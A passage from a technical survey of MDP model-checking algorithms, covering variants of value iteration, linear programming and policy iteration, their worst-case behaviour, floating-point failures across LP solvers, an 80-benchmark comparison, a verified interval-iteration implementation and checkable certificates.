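3. Once stay is below 1 in every undecided state, use the ratios to raise ℓ or lower u.
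4. Stop when stay · (u − ℓ) at the start is less than 2ε, and return reach + stay · (ℓ + u) / 2.

Step 3 requires care because lowering u can change which action is best in step 2. In the merged crossing example, the first update selects "cross", which has a stay probability of 0.3, compared with 0 for "dash", and a reach of 0.5. The ratio is therefore 0.5 / 0.7 = 5/7. Crossing is at least as good as dashing when 0.5 + 0.3u ≥ 0.7, or u ≥ 2/3. Quatmann and Katoen call this limit the decision value. Since 5/7 is above it, both bounds become 5/7 and the method stops after one update.

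If the ratio had been below 2/3, the program would have lowered u only to 2/3 and then compared the actions again. Quatmann and Katoen give an example in which the largest ratio after two updates is 0.29, although Pmax is 0.5. The decision value of 0.75 prevents the program from using 0.29 as an upper bound.

The correctness argument relies on the chosen policy remaining optimal for reach + stay · u at every step. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger, 2025) notes that the original paper stated this without proof, and gives a two-page proof. In its example, a state loops back to itself with probability 0.98 and reaches the target with probability 0.01. Interval iteration needs 682 iterations for a precision of 10⁻⁶, while sound value iteration needs one. When both start with the same bounds, sound value iteration never needs more iterations than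 interval iteration, though its advantage is small in models without such loops.

### Optimistic value iteration

Ordinary value iteration is usually accurate on the models that people analyse in practice, but it offers no proof. Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration runs it first and then tries to prove the result:

1. Run value iteration until the usual stopping rule applies.
2. Guess an upper bound for every state by adding the permitted error ε to its estimate. (For a relative error, multiply the estimate by 1 + ε.)
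3. Apply one Bellman update to the guess. If no value rises, the guess is a correct upper bound. Once the gap at the start is at most 2ε, return the midpoint.
4. If all the guessed values rise, or one falls below its lower estimate, discard the guess, tighten the stopping rule and go back to step 1. In all other cases, continue updating both sets of estimates and repeat the check.

In the merged crossing example, suppose the lower estimate has reached 0.71 and the guess is 0.72. The update gives max { 0.7, 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.72 } = 0.716. The value has not risen, so Pmax is at most 0.72. A guess of 0.71 would rise to 0.713 and fail the check.

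A guess that passes this inductive check is an upper bound on Pmax, because ordinary value iteration converges to Pmax and its estimates never exceed the guess. The estimates start at 0, which is at most the guess. If they are at most the guess before an update, monotonicity ensures that they are at most the updated guess afterwards, and the check ensures that the updated guess is no higher than the original.

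The check also catches the error in the one-state example. The naive rule stops at 10⁻⁷, so with ε = 10⁻⁶ the guess is 1.1 · 10⁻⁶. One update raises the guess to about 1.2 · 10⁻⁶, so the program rejects it. An update raises every guess below 0.5. The method then resumes value iteration from below, which remains slow in this model.

The proof holds even if the Bellman equations have more than one solution, so the check works without merging end components. In the original crossing example, a guess of 0.72 for both A and B passes. "Scout" and "back" copy the 0.72, while "cross" gives 0.716 and "dash" gives 0.7. Skipping the merging saves memory and makes the method easy to add to an existing program.

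A correct upper bound can still fail the check. Suppose the guesses are 0.72 for A and 0.723 for B, both above 5/7. If the program updates both states at once, A takes the value of B through "scout", and B takes the value of A through "back". The next update swaps them again, so one of the values rises every time. Hartmanns and Kaminski's program abandons a guess once the check has taken more than ten times as many iterations as the preceding run of value iteration. No later guess is guaranteed to pass, and they call the method a semi-algorithm, meaning that it may not terminate. It terminated on every model they tested. Any answer it returns is correct to within the permitted error, apart from rounding.

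### The exponential worst case

All of these methods need a huge number of updates on some models. Suppose a first coin toss decides whether the system heads for the goal or for failure. To get there, it must then toss 30 heads in a row, and any tails sends it back to the start. Each attempt reaches an outcome with probability 2⁻³⁰ and takes at least two steps, so even after a billion steps the system has more likely than not reached neither the goal nor failure. Each additional head required roughly doubles the number of updates needed.

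*Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues, 2025) states that ordinary, interval, sound and optimistic value iteration all need exponentially many updates in the worst case, even for Markov chains. Linear programming solves the same problem in polynomial time, but value iteration remains popular because it needs little memory and works on compressed sets of states. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that value iteration also often outperforms general-purpose linear programming solvers on common benchmarks.

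Chatterjee and colleagues' own variant, guessing value iteration, reduces the number of updates by searching for the values of a few selected states. It guesses a value for one of these states, treats the state as final with that value, and solves the rest of the model. A Bellman update at the state then shows whether the guess was too low or too high. In the merged crossing example, the update lowers a guess of 0.75 for M to 0.725 and raises a guess of 0.625 to 0.7, so the true value lies between 0.625 and 0.75. Each guess halves the interval, however slowly ordinary value iteration would converge.

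For Markov chains, the method sorts the states into levels according to the length of their shortest route to a final state. A chain with many levels must have a level near the middle that contains few states. Guessing the values of those states shortens the routes. The algorithm repeats this until every remaining state has a route of length at most √n to a final or guessed state, where n is the number of states. It guesses the values of at most 9√n states in total. The number of updates is at most (n · log(1/ε) / δ) raised to a power proportional to √n, where δ is the smallest transition probability. This is still large, but for a fixed δ it grows more slowly than any exponential function of n.

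In an MDP, the relevant routes depend on the optimal policy, which is not known in advance. It is still an open question whether a polynomial-time preparation can achieve a similar bound for MDPs. Chatterjee and colleagues' implementation in Storm therefore selects states by a heuristic and guesses values for fewer of them than the theory requires.

### Stopping rules for games

Other recent work extends two-sided bounds to stochastic games, which are MDPs in which two players with opposed aims each control some of the choices. A program cannot simply merge an end component in a game, because its states may have different values if the opponent can prevent the system from moving from one to another. The usual solution, called deflating, finds groups of states that appear to have equal values and lowers their upper bounds to that of the best action leaving the group. In the crossing example,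 deflating lowers the upper bounds of A and B from 1 to 0.8, the current bound for "cross", just as merging does.

Azeem and colleagues extended sound value iteration to games with end components. Deflating does not carry over directly, since sound value iteration derives its upper bounds from reach, stay and a single u for all states. Their algorithm finds the best exits from an end component, removes those exit states, and repeats the search in the parts that remain. It also lets a state wait for one step when an update would worsen its upper bound. Without this option, two states can alternate being undecided, and the bounds never improve.

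In concurrent games, both players choose at the same time, and each update solves a small game at every state. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) develops a two-sided method for them. Previously, the only way to guarantee the result was to run a number of iterations doubly exponential in the number of states. *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) presents the first value iteration with two-sided bounds for games in which the winner depends on which states are visited infinitely often. Earlier algorithms for these games repeatedly fixed one player's policy and computed the other player's best response, which takes a lot of computation.

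## Linear programming and policy iteration

Value iteration approaches the state values step by step, while linear programming and policy iteration can compute them exactly with exact arithmetic. Linear programming turns the MDP into one optimisation problem. Policy iteration starts from some policy and keeps changing its actions until no change improves the policy. The worst-case running times of the two methods differ greatly, and work from 2026 has settled several old questions about them.

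### The linear program

A linear program asks for the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum of variables that must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. For Pmax, Hartmanns and colleagues use one variable x(s) for each state s:

- minimise the sum of all x(s), subject to
- x(s) = 1 for every s in the target set T;
- x(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) for every other state s and every action a in A(s);
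- 0 ≤ x(s) ≤ 1 for every s.

The linear program can find a maximum probability by minimising because its inequalities already account for the maximum. A number that is at least as large as the average for each action is at least as large as the best of these averages. One Bellman update therefore raises none of the numbers in a permitted vector, so each x(s) is an upper bound on Pmax, as in the check used by optimistic value iteration. The true values also satisfy the inequalities, so they are the smallest permitted numbers in every state, and only they attain the minimum sum.

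In the crossing example, G has value 1. The only inequality for F is x(F) ≥ x(F), so minimising sets x(F) to 0. For the other two states, the task is to minimise x(A) + x(B) subject to:

- x(A) ≥ 0.7 (dash);
- x(A) ≥ x(B) (scout);
- x(B) ≥ 0.5 + 0.3 · x(A) (cross);
- x(B) ≥ x(A) (back).

The constraints for "scout" and "back" force both variables to have the same value c. Those for "dash" and "cross" require c ≥ 0.7 and c ≥ 5/7, so the minimum is c = 5/7. The false solutions of the Bellman equations, such as 0.9 for both states, also satisfy the inequalities, but minimising rules them out. The linear program therefore gives the right answer without merging end components, although merging can make it faster to solve.

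For Pmin, the program maximises the sum and reverses the inequalities. The variables for states with Pmin = 0 must first be fixed at 0. Otherwise, the crossing example would give 0.7 for A and B instead of 0.

Hartmanns and colleagues also describe ways to help the solver. Any known policy gives lower bounds on the variables. For example, dashing gives a lower bound of 0.7 on x(A). If only the starting state matters, the program can minimise just that state's variable, but the values for states that an optimal policy never visits may then be too high.

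### Counting how often each action occurs

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, a paper that first appeared in 1995, interpret the variables of the dual as a flow through the MDP. For a traveller who starts in A, let y(a) be the expected number of times that the traveller takes action a. The number of departures from each state must equal the number of arrivals, counting the start as one arrival in A:

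- y(dash) + y(scout) = 1 + 0.3 · y(cross) + y(back);
- y(cross) + y(back) = y(scout).

The dual maximises 0.7 · y(dash) + 0.5 · y(cross), the probability of arriving at G. One solution has y(scout) = y(cross) = 10/7 and the other two variables at 0. The traveller attempts to cross about 1.43 times on average, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, so the probability of arriving at G is again 5/7.

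With discounting, choosing the action with the most flow in each state gives an optimal policy, but this rule can fail for reachability. Adding 5 to both y(scout) and y(back) changes neither the balance nor the probability of arrival, but "back" then has more flow than "cross", so the rule would give the wrong action, "back", in B. Merging the end component first avoids this problem by removing both "scout" and "back".

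### Policy iteration

Ronald Howard introduced policy iteration in 1960. It alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it:

1. Start with any memoryless deterministic policy.
2. Evaluate the policy: compute the probability of reaching T from every state of its induced Markov chain.
3. Improve the policy: in each state, use these probabilities to compute the average for every action. If some action is strictly better than the current one, switch to the best. Otherwise keep the current action.
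4. Return to step 2 unless no action has changed.

Step 2 is easier than solving the Bellman equations because fixing the policy removes the maximum. Graph analysis identifies the states that cannot reach T, and once their values are set to 0, the remaining linear equations have a single solution. Littman and colleagues count on the order of N³ arithmetic operations to solve this system for N states, and on the order of M · N² for an improvement step with M actions per state.

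Starting from "dash, cross", the crossing example needs two rounds:

| Round | Policy | A | B | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dash, cross | 0.7 | 0.71 | Scouting in A gives 0.71, so A switches |
| 2 | scout, cross | 5/7 | 5/7 | No action is strictly better |

In round 1, B has value 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.71. Going back would give only 0.7, so the action at B stays "cross". In round 2, going back gives 5/7, exactly as much as crossing.

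This tie shows why the rule must keep the old action. If B switched to "back", the new policy would be "scout, back", with value 0 in both states. The next improvement step would choose "dash" in A and "cross" in B, which is the policy from round 1, so the program would repeat the same three policies forever.

Keeping the old action prevents such traps in general. Suppose the new policy never left some group of states outside T and visited all of them again and again. Take a state with the highest old value in the group. Its action under the new policy leads only to states in the group, so the average old value of its successors cannot exceed its own. The action is therefore not a strict improvement, so it must be the old action. The successors must also have the highest value, so the same argument applies to them and eventually to the whole group. No state in the group has switched actions,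 so the old policy was already trapped there. A switch therefore never creates a new trap, and each round raises the value of at least one state and lowers none.

Policy iteration terminates because there are finitely many memoryless deterministic policies and none can recur. The final values satisfy all the inequalities of the linear program, so they are upper bounds on Pmax. They are also the values of an actual policy, so they cannot exceed Pmax and therefore equal it.

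### When the evaluation is only approximate

This proof assumes exact evaluation. A large Markov chain is often easier to solve approximately, with an error of at most ε in every state. Hartmanns and colleagues prove that policy iteration can then end with a much larger error than ε. Their counterexample has one choice:

| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Start | gamble | Gamble with certainty |
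| Start | retry | Retry with certainty |
| Gamble | (only one) | goal with probability 0.1, failure with 0.9 |
| Retry | (only one) | goal with probability δ/2, failure with δ/2, Start with 1 − δ |

A player who always chooses "retry" eventually reaches either the goal or failure, with probability 0.5 each. Choosing "gamble" reaches the goal with probability only 0.1, so Pmax from Start is 0.5.

Suppose policy iteration starts with "gamble". The true values are then 0.1 for Start and Gamble, and δ/2 + (1 − δ) · 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.4δ for Retry. Retrying once before gambling gains only 0.4δ, although retrying every time gains 0.4. A solver with precision ε may return 0.1 + ε for Start and Gamble and the exact value for Retry. If 0.4δ is less than ε, "gamble" then looks better, so policy iteration keeps it and stops.

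With ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 2 · 10⁻⁶, the program compares 0.100001 for "gamble" with 0.1000008 for "retry". It reports a probability of about 0.1 when 0.5 is possible, so the error is almost 400,000 times ε. Floating-point rounding errors can hide an improvement in the same way.

Exact evaluation avoids the problem. Hartmanns and colleagues add that it is enough to be certain that one action is better than all the others. A solver that returns lower and upper bounds can provide this certainty once the bounds for two actions no longer overlap. In the counterexample, more precise evaluation would eventually separate "retry" from "gamble", but tighter bounds can never separate an exact tie, such as the one between "cross" and "back".

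### How many rounds policy iteration can take

Each round takes polynomial time, which is at most some fixed power of the input size. The difficulty is the number of rounds. Littman and colleagues describe an example by Melekopoglou and Condon for a variant that changes the action in only one state per round, the lowest-numbered state where a better action exists.

The example has a row of N/2 decision states and a parallel row of random states. In each decision state except the last, one action leads to the next decision state and the other to the next random state. Each random state except the last leads to the next state in each row with probability 0.5. The last state of each row leads to the end. Leaving the last decision state has cost 1 and all other transitions have cost 0, so the expected cost is the probability of reaching that state, and minimising it is a Pmin problem.

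The starting policy always moves to the next decision state. An optimal policy differs from it only at the second-to-last decision state, but the variant still goes through 2^(N/2−2) policies before it finds the optimum. With 100 states, that is 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion.

Howard's version updates the policy in all states at once, and for decades nobody knew whether it could be equally slow. Fearnley showed in 2010 that it can need exponentially many rounds to maximize long-run average reward, and Hollanders and colleagues extended this to discounted rewards in 2012. Hartmanns and colleagues give an exponential worst case for policy iteration without discounting.

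These examples rely on random transitions, but *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) proved that randomness is not necessary. In its discounted MDPs, every action leads to one state with certainty and no state has more than two actions, yet the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. The policies work like a binary counter, where each bit corresponds to a choice between two paths and a sequence of rounds adds one. The rewards make it worthwhile to set the lowest zero bit to one even though all the bits below it return to zero. The discount factor approaches 1 exponentially fast as states are added.

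Reachability is easy in a deterministic MDP, because every value is 0 or 1 and graph search finds it. The difficulty in Zhong and Ye's examples comes from the rewards. Even when every reward is a whole number from 0 to 88, the number of rounds can grow faster than any polynomial.

Dantzig's rule is much faster than Howard's policy iteration on deterministic MDPs. It switches only the state-action pair with the largest improvement, then evaluates the policy again. Post and Ye had already proved a polynomial bound for it that holds for every discount factor. Zhong and Ye attribute the difference to a price of anarchy, because Howard's version selects the best action for each state using the old values, without accounting for changes at other states in the same round.

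Such bad cases can persist when the input changes slightly. Smoothed analysis measures the running time after adding small random noise to a worst-case input. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) shows that variants of policy iteration for deterministic games take polynomial time on such noisy inputs. It cites a 2023 result that rules out this polynomial running time for policy iteration on MDPs with random transitions.

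### Fixed discounts and the number of digits

Khachiyan's ellipsoid method and later interior-point methods solve any linear program in polynomial time, so they can compute Pmax without the exponential worst case. These methods are only weakly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations can grow with the number of digits in the input. An MDP with a probability of 0.3000001 may need more operations than the same MDP with 0.3.

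A strongly polynomial algorithm uses a number of operations bounded by a polynomial in the number of variables and inequalities alone. The usual definition also requires that the intermediate numbers do not become too long when the input numbers are rational.

Yinyu Ye gave the first strongly polynomial algorithm for MDPs with a fixed discount factor γ in 2005, and proved in 2011 that policy iteration is also strongly polynomial in this setting. Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026), in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give the current bound for Howard's policy iteration. Up to a constant factor, the number of rounds is at most the total number of actions times log(1/(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ). The factor that depends on γ is about 60 for γ = 0.95 and about 14 million for γ = 0.999999.

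The proofs in this line of work rely on finding and discarding actions that no optimal policy uses. Graur and colleagues' own method does this explicitly by taking a policy, computing approximate values for the MDP, and using them to identify at least one suboptimal action in the policy, unless the policy is already optimal. It then removes the action and repeats the search. Choosing the policy at random in each round increases the average number of actions discarded.

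One approach to reachability is to choose a discount factor γ so close to 1 that the best policy stays the same. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) cites a result that, for long-run average rewards, this may require 1 − γ to be exponentially small, even with one player and a single random state. The bound for policy iteration then becomes exponential.

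### A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming

Until late 2026, nobody knew a strongly polynomial algorithm for general linear programs, and Graur and colleagues still describe finding one as an outstanding open problem. OpenAI resolved it with an AI-generated proof released on 24 November 2026. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) lists the algorithm among several new results on linear programming.

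OpenAI's construction includes a search for a vector of numbers, called prices, that satisfies unknown lower and upper limits. The search proposes a vector and receives an answer of "up" or "down" for each price. The answer must be correct for the limit that the vector misses by the most, but the other answers can be wrong. After a polynomial amount of work, the search returns a vector that satisfies all the limits. Lu and colleagues adapt this search to two-player games. They first replace the input numbers with short integers that preserve the outcome of every relevant comparison, so the amount of work no longer depends on the original number of digits.

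The linear program for Pmax has one variable per state and, apart from the bounds on the variables, one inequality per state and action, so it is about as large as the MDP itself. The new algorithm computes Pmax exactly in a number of operations that depends only on the numbers of states, actions and transitions. It requires neither discounting nor a lower limit on the transition probabilities, and the slow loops that delay value iteration do not affect the bound on its operations. Littman and colleagues had already pointed out that a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming would give one for MDPs.

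The bound is polynomial in the size of the explicit list of states and transitions, but a short description in a modelling language can expand into exponentially many states. Polynomial-time algorithms can also be slow in practice. Littman and colleagues wrote that those of their day ran so slowly that people rarely used them.

For games with a fixed number k of random states, Lu and colleagues give a strongly polynomial algorithm. It uses at most N raised to a power proportional to 2ᵏ operations, where N is the size of the game. Their result also covers reachability, because if the target earns a reward of 1 in every step forever and no other state earns a reward, the long-run average is 1 on paths that reach the target and 0 on all others. An MDP needs no restriction on k, because its linear program covers any number of random states.

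### What the Hirsch result means for simplex methods

OpenAI's papers of the same date also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the simplex method. The inequalities of a linear program define a polyhedron, and in the programs considered here, if an optimum exists, at least one corner attains it. The simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges, and a pivot rule, such as Dantzig's rule for MDPs, determines which edge to take.

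The original Hirsch conjecture, from the early days of linear programming, held that a path of at most n − d edges connects any two corners of a polyhedron with n flat sides in d dimensions. Santos refuted it in 2010 with a polyhedron that needs slightly more. The polynomial version claimed only that some polynomial in n and d bounds the length of the shortest path. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the new result, which has a machine-checked proof in Lean, shows that every such bound fails on some polyhedron. Therefore, no pivot rule can guarantee polynomial running time for a simplex method that visits only exact corners.

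Huiberts expects the new result to have little effect in practice. The smallest polyhedron in the construction has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, and real simplex programs do not follow the textbook method. For example, they slightly shift the limits in the inequalities. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time. Together, the two results prove that the shifts can make the method faster.

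The linear programs of MDPs do have short routes. In the flow program of a discounted MDP with some flow starting in every state, each corner corresponds to one memoryless deterministic policy, and each edge to a change of action in one state. Two policies differ in at most N states, so a route of at most N edges connects them. One such route to an optimal policy improves at every step, because as long as the current policy is not optimal, switching some state to its optimal action improves it. The difficulty is knowing which state to switch. In Melekopoglou and Condon's example, one switch would be enough, but the rule that always picks the lowest-numbered state makes that switch only after exponentially many others.

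## Numerical errors, solver comparisons and checkable certificates

Linear programming and policy iteration compute Pmax exactly with exact arithmetic, but most programs run them in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of digits. The usual double-precision format has 53 significant binary digits and cannot represent even the probability 0.7 of the crossing example exactly. The resulting rounding errors are usually harmless, but on some models they lead to an answer of 1/2 when the correct one is 2/3.

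### Two chains that lead back to the start

Hartmanns and colleagues constructed a family of MDPs on which every floating-point implementation they tested fails if the model is large enough. These MDPs are the earlier game with the actions "move" and "jump", for which value iteration gave a wrong result. The states are numbered from −n to n. The player starts at 0, wins at n and loses at −n.

| State | Action | What happens |
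|---|---|---|
| 0 | move | 1 or −1, with probability 0.5 each |
| 1 to n − 1 | move | one state up with probability 0.5, back to 0 with 0.5 |
| −1 to −(n − 1) | move | one state down with probability 0.5, back to 0 with 0.5 |
| all except 0, n and −n | jump | n or −n, with probability 0.5 each |

The best policies always move until they reach n − 1 or −(n − 1), the last state of a chain. Both are equally likely, and every other attempt returns to the start, so the value v of the start is the average of these two states' values. To maximise v, the player moves at n − 1, which has value 0.5 + 0.5v, and jumps at −(n − 1), which has value 0.5. Solving v = (0.5 + 0.5v + 0.5) / 2 gives v = 2/3. To minimise v, the player jumps at n − 1 and moves at −(n − 1), so v = (0.5 + 0.5v) / 2, which gives v = 1/3.

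The length n does not affect these values, but attempts rarely reach the last state of a chain when n is large. With n = 20, about one attempt in 262,000 does, and naive value iteration in Storm and mcsta returns 0.247 for the minimum and 0.500 for the maximum. For the minimum, each round of updates raises the estimate v by 2⁻¹⁹ · (0.5 − 1.5v). The tools stop when the rise is less than a millionth of v, which happens at v = 0.247.

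Linear programming and policy iteration last only a little longer. With default settings, these are the largest n for which each one is correct to within 0.01:

| Method or solver | Largest n |
|---|---|
| COPT, CPLEX, Gurobi | 18 |
| Policy iteration in Storm | 20 |
| HiGHS, Mosek | 22 |
| GLPK | 24 |
| Glop | 25 |
| lp_solve | 28 |
| SoPlex | 34 |

For larger n, nearly all of them report about 1/2 for both the minimum and the maximum. Glop and GLPK at first get only the maximum wrong, but they also return a wrong minimum from n = 29 and n = 52, respectively. The sound variants of value iteration give correct bounds but take far too long as n grows. Storm's exact arithmetic gives the right answers but also takes longer.

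### Why tighter tolerances only postpone the failure

A floating-point solver accepts numbers that violate an inequality of the linear program by less than a tolerance. In the two-chain model, a large error in the answer causes only a tiny violation.

Suppose the solver gives the start the value 1/2 instead of 2/3. Moving at n − 1 then has value 0.75, moving one state earlier has value 0.625, and the excess over 1/2 halves with each state closer to the start, so state 1 has value 1/2 + 2⁻ⁿ. State −1 has value 1/2, because jumping is the best choice there. The inequality for the start requires x(0) to be at least the average of these two values, which is 1/2 + 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. The wrong answer violates only this inequality, and only by 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. Its values also have a smaller sum than the correct ones, and the linear program minimises that sum.

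Gurobi's default tolerance is 10⁻⁶. At n = 18 the violation is about 1.9 · 10⁻⁶, which is too large, but at n = 19 it is about 0.95 · 10⁻⁶, so the solver accepts the wrong answer. This matches the limit in the table. HiGHS has a default of 10⁻⁷ and therefore lasts until n = 22. When Hartmanns and colleagues gave both solvers the same tolerance, they failed at the same lengths:

| Tolerance | Largest n with correct results |
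|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 12 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 15 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 18 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 22 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 25 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 28 |

Making the tolerance ten times stricter allows only three or four more states, and Gurobi's minimum tolerance is 10⁻⁹. Even a tolerance of zero would not help at n = 53, where the required value is 1/2 + 2⁻⁵⁴, which double precision rounds to 1/2. Therefore, no single tolerance can guarantee a given precision for all models.

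### Results on 80 benchmarks

The two-chain model is artificial, so it does not show how often such errors occur elsewhere. In a comparison published in March 2026, Hartmanns and colleagues ran Storm and mcsta with ten linear programming solvers on 80 benchmark instances, each consisting of a model and a query. Fifty instances came from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection of models. Another 18 were grid worlds, and 12 came from a collection of models with non-trivial end components. Of the 80 queries, 35 were for a probability and 45 for an expected reward.

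The comparison was limited to instances on which at least one algorithm had needed more than 5 seconds and at least one had finished within 120 seconds. Most runs were limited to 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. A result counted as wrong if it differed from a known reference value by more than 0.1%. Nine instances have no reference value, so wrong answers on those would have gone unnoticed.

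| Method | Tool | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive value iteration | Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Naive value iteration | mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Optimistic value iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Interval iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Policy iteration, exact | Storm | 27 | 0 | 53 |
| Linear programming, Gurobi | Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear programming, COPT | mcsta | 44 | 1 | 35 |
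| Linear programming, HiGHS | mcsta | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| Linear programming, Mosek | mcsta | 32 | 0 | 48 |
| Linear programming, CPLEX | mcsta | 28 | 1 | 51 |
| Linear programming, Glop | mcsta | 19 | 0 | 61 |
| Linear programming, SoPlex | Storm | 11 | 1 | 68 |
| Linear programming, SoPlex, exact | Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Linear programming, GLPK | Storm | 7 | 0 | 73 |
| Linear programming, lp_solve | mcsta | 6 | 0 | 74 |
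| Linear programming, Z3, exact | Storm | 1 | 0 | 79 |

Naive value iteration was the fastest method, but it gave wrong answers on 6 to 9% of the instances. The sound variants avoid these errors but take moderately longer, and none of them was consistently the fastest. They made no errors in Storm, but in mcsta optimistic value iteration gave 2 wrong results, interval iteration 12 and sound value iteration 13. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute these at least partly to bugs in the code that merges end components, which a proof of the method's soundness does not cover.

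The results of policy iteration depend on how the program evaluates each policy. It gave no wrong results with optimistic value iteration or a direct equation solver, 3 with naive value iteration, and as many as 10 with some other approximate solvers. The exact version solved more instances than the floating-point version with the same direct solver, possibly because rounding errors cause needless policy changes. Solving one strongly connected component at a time raised its total from 27 instances to as many as 50.

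Linear programming was almost always slower than the other methods, although it is the only one of the three that takes polynomial time in the worst case. Gurobi solved 47 instances with its dual simplex method, which can take exponential time, and 42 with its polynomial-time barrier method.

Tightening the tolerance reduced the number of wrong results on these benchmarks, though not steadily. At a tolerance of 10⁻³, Gurobi returned 9 wrong results and HiGHS 8. HiGHS returned none at 10⁻⁶ but two at 10⁻⁷. At 10⁻⁹, neither solver returned any, but more runs reached the time limit.

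### Where value iteration does worst, and how to choose a method

Value iteration performed worst on a separate set of 200 models from runtime monitoring. A monitor observes a running system through noisy sensors and computes from the observations so far how risky it is to continue. Each model replays a history of 50 to 1,000 observations. A simulated run restarts when it contradicts them, so only matching runs count. Most runs therefore restart, as in the two-chain model. Naive value iteration was wrong on many of these models, and the value iteration variants did clearly worse than policy iteration and linear programming.

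Hartmanns and colleagues conclude that no method is best for all models. On the general benchmarks, they found that optimistic value iteration performs well, as does policy iteration when it starts from a policy found by a short run of value iteration. If a model takes too long, they suggest trying four configurations, chosen for speed: value iteration in Storm and in mcsta with different preprocessing, policy iteration in Storm, and interval iteration in mcsta. Not all four suit users who need a guarantee, since the list includes naive value iteration.

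They also warn researchers against drawing conclusions from a few similar models or from a single computer. For more than ten benchmarks, it was not unusual for two algorithms to differ by 30% in speed on one machine and hardly at all on another. Listing the states in a random order made value iteration two to eight times slower. *Benchmark Data for The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* provides the log files and the exact command for each run, so others can repeat the runs.

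### Exact fractions and safe rounding

A solver can avoid rounding errors by computing with fractions whose numerators and denominators are whole numbers of any length. These numbers can get longer as the computation proceeds. In the crossing example, value iteration produces 0.7, 0.71, 0.713 and 0.7139, so each further attempt adds a digit. In larger models, the numerators and denominators can become so long that arithmetic takes up most of the running time. Rational search, an exact variant of value iteration, solved only 25 of the 80 benchmarks. SoPlex's exact mode starts with a floating-point phase to save time, but it crashed on numerically difficult models.

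Safe rounding takes much less computation. IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, lets a program choose the rounding direction. In interval iteration, the program rounds every operation down for the lower estimates and up for the upper estimates. The true value then stays between them, however many rounding errors accumulate.

This works even if rounding makes the program choose the wrong action. Suppose two actions have true averages of 0.71 and 0.70, and their rounded lower estimates are 0.68 and 0.69. The program picks the second action, but its estimate of 0.69 is still below the true maximum of 0.71. The stopping rule is also safe, because if the rounded bounds differ by less than the permitted error, the exact bounds do too.

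With safe rounding, the bounds may not meet. When an update should raise the lower bound by less than the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers, rounding down cancels the increase. The program may then return an interval that is correct but too wide.

### A verified version of interval iteration

Besides rounding, errors can come from mistakes in an algorithm or its implementation. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration omits a detail that affects only one of the 78 models in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set. They also found that mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards never finishes on some inputs. To rule out such mistakes for reachability, they used Isabelle/HOL to prove an implementation of interval iteration correct. The proof runs from the mathematical definition of an MDP down to LLVM code, a low-level language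 that compilers translate into machine instructions.

They began with a proof about real numbers and then replaced each real number with a floating-point number known to lie below or above it, which avoids estimating the size of every rounding error. The numbers must be non-negative, because multiplication can otherwise turn a lower bound into an upper one. For example, −2 is a lower bound for 1, but (−2) · (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 · 1. The code stores each transition probability twice, once rounded down and once rounded up.

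The final theorem states that if the input is a well-formed MDP with merged end components, the two lists of numbers the program returns are lower and upper bounds on the true values. The proof that the bounds meet holds only for exact arithmetic. In tests on 49 benchmark instances with between one million and 100 million states, the bounds always came within 10⁻⁶ of each other. The verified code was about as fast as the two unverified versions in mcsta. It needed almost the same amount of memory as the version that also uses safe rounding, and about 20% more than the other.

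Earlier verified programs for discounted MDPs used exact arithmetic and could not compete in speed. The guarantee for the new program still depends on some unverified code, including the part of mcsta that reads the model, the step that merges end components, and a short piece that converts fractions to floating-point numbers.

### Certificates

Verifying a whole program takes a lot of work, and a later change to the code can require a new proof. The alternative is to let any program compute the answer and to verify only a small checker. The program returns a certificate, extra data the checker uses to confirm the answer. Chatterjee and colleagues developed such certificates for reachability and expected rewards in arbitrary finite MDPs.

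A certificate for an upper bound on Pmax lists one number for each state. The checker applies one Bellman update and confirms that no number rises, as in optimistic value iteration.

The reverse check, that no update lowers any number in the list, does not prove a lower bound, because false solutions of the Bellman equations also pass it. In the crossing example, a list with 0.9 for both A and B passes because of the loop of "scout" and "back", although the true value is 5/7.

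The certificate for a lower bound therefore also contains a rank for each state, which is a whole number or infinity. An action is increasing if the average of its successors' numbers is at least the number of the current state. The checker confirms three conditions:

1. One Bellman update lowers none of the numbers.
2. Every state with a finite rank, apart from the targets, has an increasing action that can lead to a state of lower rank.
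3. Every state with a positive number has a finite rank.

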